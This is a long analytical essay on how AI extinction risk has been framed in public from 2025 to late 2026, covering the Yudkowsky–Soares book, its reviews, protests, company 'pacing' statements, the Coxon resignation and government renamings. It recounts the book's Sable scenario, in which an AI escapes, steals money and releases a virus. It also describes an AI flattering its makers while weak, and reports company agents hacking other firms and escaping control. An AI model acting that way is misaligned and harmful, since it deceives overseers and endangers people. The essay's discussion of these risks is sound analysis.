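When MIRI announced the book in May 2025, Bensinger wrote in *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* that humanity was still racing ahead because too few people knew of the danger and some who did were afraid of looking silly. A title that people can repeat could help with both problems, since someone who would be embarrassed to predict the end of the world can ask a friend whether she has heard of the book.

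In the comments on *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, a LessWrong user described explaining the argument to ordinary people, who say it's neat and then bring up the weather. Another user thought this reaction was mostly right. People constantly hear wild claims they can't check, so they usually wait to take one seriously until someone near them does.

### What "it" means

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) also states its thesis in a full sentence, with more conditions than the title.

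| Full sentence | Title |
|---|---|
| An artificial superintelligence | "It" |
| Built with methods "remotely like current techniques" | Omitted |
| Based on something like today's understanding of AI | Omitted |
| By any company or group, anywhere | "Anyone" |
| Everyone on Earth will die | "Everyone dies" |

Someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before they build a superintelligence could accept the full sentence and reject the title. The LessWrong post *The title is reasonable* (2025) makes this point to critics who, in its author's view, disagree with the book less than they think. The post takes "it" to mean an AI smart enough to defeat humanity, or one cunning enough to gain that much power without getting caught. Today's chatbots don't count, nor does a specialised system for medical research, which Yudkowsky and Soares would be glad to have. They don't claim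 to know when anyone will build "it".

The two omitted conditions make the claim more careful, but they are vague, which also makes it harder to refute. In the post, "current techniques" means any method in which engineers grow a system through training and can't see inside it, so they can't predict how it will behave. But if a superintelligence arrived and nobody died, a defender of the book could always answer that the techniques or the understanding must have improved enough.

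The title also omits any doubt. In their online answers to readers, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't mean complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might still perform a miracle. Yet they write in the book that they do not mean their thesis "as hyperbole". These statements are compatible, because someone who shouts that warning means it. But the comparison is flawed because, unlike the danger of poison, the danger they describe is disputed.

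### The four hours behind the title

The first part of the book explains why a superintelligence would want the wrong things. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well, without choosing its goals directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes. Humans still came to want other things, such as Buddhist enlightenment, film careers or fentanyl, and they invented contraception.

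The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book review* retells an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a company trains a chatbot named Mink to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat happily forever. With one complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills the human ones. With another, it finds that certain strings of nonsense trigger its sense of a good chat more strongly than any chat does, much as opioids work on people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such complications at once, so nobody could predict what the system would end up wanting. While Mink is still weak, it says what its makers like to hear.

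Paul Christiano objected to the evolution analogy in 2022, and a commenter on Soares's announcement raised the objection again. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape an AI deliberately, whereas evolution had no plan. People carefully bred for friendliness would probably turn out friendly, at least within the range of ordinary human behaviour. A defender of the book replied that the question is how such creatures would behave outside the conditions they were bred in. Developers can't test in advance what a system will do once it is able to overpower them, so neither the analogy nor the reply settles how it would behave then.

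The second part is a story about an AI called Sable. It escapes from its company, steals cryptocurrency to rent computers, and recruits people who believe it is their AI boyfriend. It then releases a virus that causes what feels like a light cold and, a month later, cancer. Humanity, desperate for cures, gives Sable more and more computing power until Sable no longer needs people.

Alexander found the book's story unnecessarily dramatic. The plot needs a new technique that suddenly makes one system far more capable, so nobody has years to watch weaker systems misbehave. MIRI and more moderate worriers disagree on precisely this point, and he thought the book should have argued that such a jump will happen. He also pointed out that every twist gives readers another chance to stop believing. *The title is reasonable* defends the story by arguing that all its technologies have precedents.

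In the third part, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would inspect every large collection of AI chips, limit unlicensed owners to a handful of chips each, and ban research that makes training cheaper. As in Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, the last resort would be to bomb a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear war. The treaty has to cover the whole world because, as "If Anyone" in the title implies, a single exception would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

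Readers who know the long version of the claim can dispute single words of the title. Some object to "everyone", because sparing humanity might take so few resources that even a slightly kind AI would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the hope that an AI might keep people as pets by pointing out that humans keep dogs, not wolves, and asking readers to consider what happened to the wolves. Others object to "it", because there may be no sharp line between systems that can outthink humanity and systems that can't. If so, people could keep making a takeover more difficult as AI improves, a possibility the title leaves out.

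### Complaints about the title

*The title is reasonable* lists three complaints from people who share much of the worry: that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated, that their overconfidence would damage the whole field's credibility, and that the most extreme version of a view gets the most attention. The post rejects the first, because the pair plainly believe what they wrote, and is most sympathetic to the third. It suggests that anyone who thinks everyone would *probably* die should argue for that in public.

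The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog joked that his rebuttal would begin "If Anyone Builds It, Low Odds Anyone Dies" and continue with remarks about serious challenges and global cooperation. He guessed that editors would like it less than the original. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to the blogger's review at length and praised him for arguing in good faith.

MIRI could accept the loss of detail partly because it planned to put the detail elsewhere. Its 2024 strategy called for a "short, powerful book" and an online reference for the complexity the book would have to leave out. The reference has a page for each chapter. *Resources for Chapter 5* first lists questions the book covers, such as why an AI wouldn't just leave us alone in such a big universe, and then goes on to others.

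Soares said that the test readers were mostly "completely uninformed folks", and that answers to informed sceptics would go online. This saved general readers from a lot of specialist argument, but it also left out the failure of MIRI's workshops, where mathematicians tried to design an AI that would let people correct its mistakes and nobody came up with a really good idea. *The title is reasonable* treats this failure as a large part of why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident, and calls it a mistake to leave it out of the book.

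### Buyers, endorsers and reviewers

Bensinger estimated that 10,000 pre-orders would probably put the book on the bestseller list and 20,000 almost certainly would. He asked supporters to buy single copies because bulk orders wouldn't help. The book reached *The New York Times* lists dated 5 October 2025. Pre-orders count as first-week sales, and MIRI had spent four months collecting them from its supporters, so the listing is weak evidence of wider interest.

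Copies that are bought may also go unread. When somebody suggested sending the book to every office in Congress, a commenter replied that such gifts often end up in charity shops, and that he had one such gift downstairs with the letter to the congressman still inside. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups, possibly including free copies.

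The book's endorsers include the actor Stephen Fry, Max Tegmark and two former national security officials. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, called it "essential reading". Bruce Schneier, who regretted signing the 2023 extinction statement, called it a "sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI", without giving a view on extinction. The retired general Jack Shanahan wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but that this might reflect a failure of his imagination. The publicity also cites the 2023 statement as a warning of a "serious risk of human extinction", though the statement doesn't contain the word "serious".

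Some reviewers assessed the argument. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, found that it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. In *The Times Literary Supplement*, Gary Marcus called the situation worrying, but much less so than the book suggests. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the argument readable but "fatally flawed". Tom Whipple of *The Times* found the claims credible but hoped they were wrong. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

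Others responded mostly to the title. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the belief that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will then inevitably kill everyone. The first half misstates their view. They wrote the book to prevent such machines from being built, and its title begins with "if", a condition the review leaves out.

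A third group of reviewers focused on the authors and didn't explain why an AI would or wouldn't kill people. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared reading the book to being stuck in a room with students on their first mushroom trip. Grace Byron, in *The Washington Post*, thought the authors sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". The *New Statesman*'s review, by Gareth Watkins, was largely about Yudkowsky's legacy, which Watkins thought had made the world sillier.

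Some critics of the book's argument also criticized the people making it. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker said that the book lacked an evidence-based scientific case, under a headline calling such people "useful idiots". He did grant that they were earnest and not grifters.

Some reviewers wanted more explanation than a four-hour book gave them. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book vague and abstract; its writer had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why current safety research may fail. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk*, thought the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's older and much longer writings.

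### Does the warning help the companies?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a professor of management in Tunis, argues that the book and *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, distract people from the concentration of money and computing power in a few companies. He borrows much of this argument from Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism". He divides risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and the control of computing by four firms, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence. He writes that confusing the two misdirects money, lets the biggest companies claim that only they can be trusted with AI, and makes people accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

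He doesn't measure whether attention or money has moved from one kind of risk to the other. The charge also fits this book poorly, because a treaty that put every large data centre under inspection and banned further progress would hurt the companies he worries about more than most antitrust cases would. His complaint is stronger against people who warn about AI and then argue that they should build it first.

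El Louadi also argues that nobody has ever observed an AI improving itself in a sustained way without human direction, but that evidence is now dated. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. This is far from an intelligence explosion, but critics can no longer claim that nothing since 1965 has given the idea any support.

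He also says the book claims that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no such date. Soares told Kaste that it "could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years".

### Slogans on the street

MIRI chose not to invest in protests and was happy to leave them to others. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty that halts the training of the most powerful systems until people know how to make them safe. In June 2025 its supporters chanted "Stop the race, it's unsafe" and "Test, don't guess" outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing. The second slogan is a much weaker demand than the group's name, because a company could meet it without pausing anything.

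StopAI, based around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Unlike a pause, a permanent ban is incompatible with MIRI's hope of building superintelligence one day, but that difference is easy to miss when a placard says only "pause" or "stop".

In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Michaël Trazzi, one of the London strikers, had a demand that was too long for a slogan. He wanted Demis Hassabis to declare publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same.

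After the book came out, its website began collecting pledges for a march in Washington that would happen only if 100,000 people signed up. The condition means nobody has to march alone, which deals with the fear of looking silly that Bensinger described.

### The long versions grew too

While some public wording has become shorter, long treatments also seem to have become more common and more widely read. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, runs to about 70 pages. It follows an imaginary AI company almost month by month and then splits into two endings, one of which kills nearly everyone. JD Vance told *The New York Times* in May that he had read it.

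Alexander calls *AI 2027* boring compared with the story of Sable, and he means this as praise. In *AI 2027*, the AI gradually becomes misaligned during testing, the company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people give it control of the economy because that makes money. This title also caused some confusion. El Louadi summarises the scenario as saying that superhuman AI is "likely by 2027", but Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year and put the even-odds date at 2028. Some of his co-authors expected a longer wait.

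Podcasts are longer still. In February 2023, Yudkowsky spent nearly two hours on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency show, in an episode called "We're All Gonna Die". That spring he talked for more than three hours with Lex Fridman and for about four with Dwarkesh Patel. Episodes of Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* often last well over an hour. A YouTube video of about half an hour retelling *AI 2027*, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", got several million views within months. That is far more people than will ever read a 70-page scenario, but YouTube's count includes those who left before the end.

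MIRI expects short and long versions of its message to lead people to each other. Its strategy distinguishes "wave" content, such as social media posts and talk shows, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which lasts for years. Someone might hear of the danger on a talk show, look it up, read the book, and then follow MIRI online, where they see regular reminders. Similarly, listeners heard Soares say the title in Kaste's radio report, which lasted a few minutes, and its web page offered them a longer episode and a reading list that included the "useful idiots" rebuttal.

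Clips also come from long interviews. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host summarised the argument as a claim that AI "might kill us". Soares corrected him, saying that if the machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." That answer would fit in a ten-second video and, unlike the book's title, includes a reason.

No one knows how many people go from the short version to the long one. MIRI admits that it finds the effect of its various channels hard to measure. Alexander suspects that most people who think they know the case for AI danger have heard only a few stray sentences of it, much as everyone knows about the *Odyssey* but hardly anyone has read a line of it.

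## Company warnings and the resignation post of September 2026

MIRI believed that many people at other organisations shared its fears in private but said something weaker in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, accused executives and senior researchers at the leading AI companies of the same thing. Those companies had been publishing warnings about their own technology since 2023, and the wording had changed a good deal.

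### From "extinction" to "pacing"

OpenAI used its strongest language early. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international inspection agency. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* quotes their reason: "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive."

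Six weeks later Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a new research team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and admitted that they did not know how to control such a system. They gave themselves four years to find a solution, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. The announcement also advertised jobs, so its warning was partly a way to recruit engineers who wanted to prevent extinction.

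In 2025 the companies sounded more relaxed, and two of their leaders put reassuring adjectives in front of some of the field's more alarming nouns. Altman's June essay, "The Gentle Singularity", opens by claiming that the takeoff has started, then remarks on how ordinary life still feels. He wanted researchers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In July Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta would build "personal superintelligence", an AI that helps users pursue their own goals, and mentioned safety only briefly.

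Dario Amodei of Anthropic was gloomier. In a 38-page essay in January 2026, quoted by Axios, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". But he also advised readers to avoid "doomerism", which he used to mean both believing that doom is inevitable and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was telling people to take the danger seriously, but not too seriously, and not to speak of it too plainly.

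"Pacing" became the companies' preferred word that summer. On 28 July 2026 employees of about a dozen AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) counted 1,293 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text as companies within hours.

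The employees asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which made the statement much easier to sign than the pause letter of 2023. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz admired this choice, as well as the drafters' decisions to avoid the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and not to spell out the full threat. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

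Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. Its central sentence is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei now wanted an actual slowdown, though he added that companies would keep training models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

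Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He compared studying those models to investigating human psychology with experiments on bacteria.

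| Text | Danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | "Existential risk" | An international inspection agency |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Disempowerment "or even human extinction" | Four years of research |
| Altman, June 2025 | Safety problems still to solve | Solve alignment, then spread the benefits |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | New safety concerns | Superintelligence for every user |
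| Employees, July 2026 | Progress beyond human control | Tools for slowing down later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Slower progress, starting now |

The 2026 texts describe a less final danger than OpenAI's did in 2023, but Amodei's proposal would require more of the companies. OpenAI could hire researchers and wait for an inspection agency without delaying any models.

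### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes much of the thread, including his complaint that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they must win the race because somebody less careful would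 otherwise. He called this a "hubristic gamble". According to Insider.gr's Greek report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Most of this is testimony about what insiders believe. Coxon gave little of the argument for why AI would kill anybody, so readers who wanted to check his claims had to rely on his colleagues, several of whom responded. Within hours, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Another Anthropic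 safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026).

The July statement is evidence for Coxon's complaint about careful phrasing. Its text does not mention anybody dying, but Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in an optional comment alongside his signature. Coxon's colleagues may have had honest reasons for the milder wording, since more people will sign a milder statement and some who signed this one did not share Gao's fears.

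### How far the posts travelled

Researchers had left these companies with public warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two of these earlier warnings.

| Post | Best-known phrase | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
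| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

*Fortune* disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for this article, although an editor checked the facts. Other sources support Coxon's figure. An Associated Press report in *Fortune*, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), also gave 100 million, Axios gave more than 110 million, and the blogger paddo gave 169 million by 13 September. Paddo put that at 28 times Leike's total, which would make Leike's about 6 million. This agrees with Lichtenberg, but the blog post came out three days after his article and may have relied on it. Lichtenberg is the only source here for Sharma's million.

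The Associated Press overstated the posts' reach when it wrote that 100 million people had seen them. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can produce several. The three figures also cover different lengths of time, but even if Sharma's total eventually tripled, Coxon's would be more than 50 times as large.

### Why this one spread

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument made the difference and calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the best-known phrases differ. Leike's is about priorities at one company, and Sharma's doesn't specify the peril or who is causing it. Coxon said that everybody's life was at stake and, unlike the extinction statement of 2023, named the companies responsible, so readers could see at once whom to be angry with. Blunt wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Eliezer Yudkowsky told readers of *TIME* in 2023 that everyone on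 Earth would die, and politicians did not respond to him like this.

Hubinger's support probably mattered more. Axios said it made the warning "vastly more explosive". Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so rank alone doesn't explain the effect. A company can portray a departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when its head of alignment science agrees with the employee and stays in his own job. Hubinger replied while the post was still spreading, so nobody can tell how far it would have spread without him.

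Many Americans were already angry at the industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64 percent said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71 percent opposed a data centre near them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Axios also lists jobs among the grievances. When Leike resigned in 2024, pollsters had hardly begun to ask about data centres.

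This fits the comparison with Leike better than the one with Sharma. Lichtenberg dates the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026, when Sharma resigned. Anger may have kept growing until September, but people who resent their power bills don't necessarily believe that AI will kill them, and the polls show only that they had a reason to listen.

The summer's incidents came between Sharma's post and Coxon's. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own agents had also hacked other companies. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares these reports to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one suspects an infestation. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, as feeling that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one researcher's impression, and nobody was hurt. But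 by September the companies themselves had reported AI agents escaping their makers' control, which a sceptic could still have dismissed in February as a story from films.

Lichtenberg's last explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When people repeat a fear, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so more people repeat it, even without new evidence.

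A related idea, the information cascade, explains how this can happen even if everybody reasons sensibly. Suppose each reader has a private hunch about whether a warning is sound, and all the hunches are equally reliable. The first two readers believe the warning and share it. The third has doubts, but two people apparently disagree with her, so she reasonably follows them and shares it too. Every later reader is in the same position, so even after a thousand people have shared the warning, their behaviour reflects only the first two hunches.

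Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 169 million views are not evidence that he is right, that he deserves more belief than Sharma, or that the public is hysterical. People who dislike a popular warning are often tempted to use the theory to dismiss it as hysteria.

The theory also leaves a large role for luck. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download unknown songs from a website. They divided most of the visitors into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The same song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another, although the best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely succeeded. Coxon's post might have ended up with numbers like Leike's if its first hour had gone differently, but there is no way to test this.

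The incidents and the anger gave Coxon an audience that Leike lacked, Hubinger made him harder to dismiss, and a cascade could then have multiplied the effect. The incidents best explain why Coxon's case differed from Sharma's, because the most serious ones came to light after Sharma had left. We can only guess how much each cause contributed.

### Politicians and rival companies respond

Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders took up the warning within about two days. In Britain, according to Lichtenberg, a former Treasury minister soon called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

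Later that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. Sanders and Casar chose "ban" and "pause", the kind of words the July statement had avoided.

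Company leaders supported "pacing" instead. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to Notizie.it's *Meta AI*, and had complained in August that discussions of AI were full of pessimism.

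The governments that would have to make pacing work were less keen on it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

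### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people read Hubinger's reply as "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion. The charge dated back to at least 2023, when the journalist Brian Merchant wrote that a company need not worry about scaring customers away when it sells "the fearsome power that your service promises", a line that Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes. In May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned, the column *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (QOSHE, 2026) accused Anthropic of issuing warnings and then taking in tens of billions of dollars.

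In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its most popular pickup truck may burst into flames, and adding that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison criticizes the companies' behavior well, but it doesn't support the theory that fear sells, because buyers would avoid a truck that might catch fire. Merchant's theory works only if buyers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Investors may well do so, but a hospital choosing software probably won't.

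Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." A marketer would say that too, so his actions are better evidence. He told the public that his employer was acting irresponsibly just before it went public, and David Sacks responded by asking Anthropic to postpone the sale. Axios also points out that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given similar odds for years, long before there were shares to sell. The companies' own texts also fit the marketing theory poorly. If talk of extinction brought in money, one would expect more of it in 2025, when the companies were raising and spending enormous sums, but Altman and Zuckerberg were reassuring that year.

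A sincere warning can still help the company whose staff give it, and the better critics don't assume that anyone is lying. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters asked very little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. He thinks the industry has used old stories about intelligent machines, and the public's awe of clever engineers, to set the terms of the debate. He objects to this framing more than to any particular probability of catastrophe.

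Ball is right that skill at training models doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity. But his own examples count against his claim that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. He traces the warnings to Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom was selling AI. The founders of OpenAI took up an argument that academics and independent researchers had already made. Futrelle adds that the summer's incidents do not depend on anybody's authority, because outside researchers found some of them.

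Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, treats the dispute over motives as largely beside the point. Marcetic cites a report that a chatbot falsely claimed a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that the US military had sent planes before officials noticed the error. He uses the case to shift attention from superintelligence to faulty AI that people trust too much. Such an error is also a plausible way for AI to contribute to a catastrophe, since a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear.

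In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, so Karpf doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast it goes, even if everything in Amodei's essay is honest.

### November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave lawmakers a larger role. Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

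He also attacked the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it. Whether or not he had Coxon in mind, this is a reply to "gambling with our lives", and to anyone who reads Hubinger's 10 percent as a fixed fact about AI. Coxon could accept most of this argument. He had called for coordination because he thought people could still improve the odds, and he objected to companies that kept taking the risk in the meantime.

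On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long post that began, "Superintelligence is arriving." An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, with Claude's help. The proof was still unverified, but Wang treated it as a sign that AI would soon surpass people in nearly every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

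"Handover" is a new word for what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which people gradually give up their decisions to machines. It is less frightening than Coxon's wording, and it implies that people would hand over control themselves and could refuse. Wang's hope that everyone would have "greater agency and empowerment" resembles what Zuckerberg had promised in 2025, but Wang thought the industry would have to leave its "default path" to get there.

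Some readers were scornful. Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda* reports that people asked whether Meta would use superintelligence to show them better advertisements, and that others thought Wang was selling a story. Sanders called the warning "scary stuff" and wanted "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it.

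In a second post the next day, Wang conceded that leaders of other companies had said much of this before, but said his point was that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). As evidence of Meta's caution, he wrote that the company had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted all the companies to spend most of their computing power on customers instead of on self-improving AI. He did not promise that Meta would stop if the others carried on.

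## Governments rename the subject

In 2025, officials in London and Washington changed some names, mainly to remove the word "safety". Later, the US government had been calling all AI "Super Intelligence" for two months when Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, so Common Dreams had to explain to its readers that he didn't mean Donald Trump's "inane alternative word for artificial intelligence".

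### Dropping "safety" in 2025

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, succeeded the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley in 2023. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that large companies may ask for safety rules because these protect them from competitors. He didn't claim that a catastrophe was unlikely. He said safety concerns would not be abandoned, but "focus matters". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Dario Amodei called the event a missed opportunity.

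Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to leaving out bias, and other critics suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The new name does not suggest alignment research, but that July the institute announced a fund of about £15 million for it.

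In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and such standards would no longer limit innovators. Critics thought the body had gone from checking the industry to promoting it. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, but it was also to keep testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

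The new names therefore make the change in the work look larger than it was, but they do suggest a different problem. "Safety" covers accidents as well as attacks, while "security" brings to mind an enemy, so it poorly describes a company losing control of its own system. Neither government presented evidence that such a loss of control had become less likely.

### The vote and the order

On 19 September 2026, eleven days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Trump asked his followers to choose a better name for AI. He offered Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*, he removed "Supreme" the next day because it was "losing badly", which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court. On 22 September he announced a name that had not been an option, telling the United Nations General Assembly that AI would be called "Super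 Intelligence".

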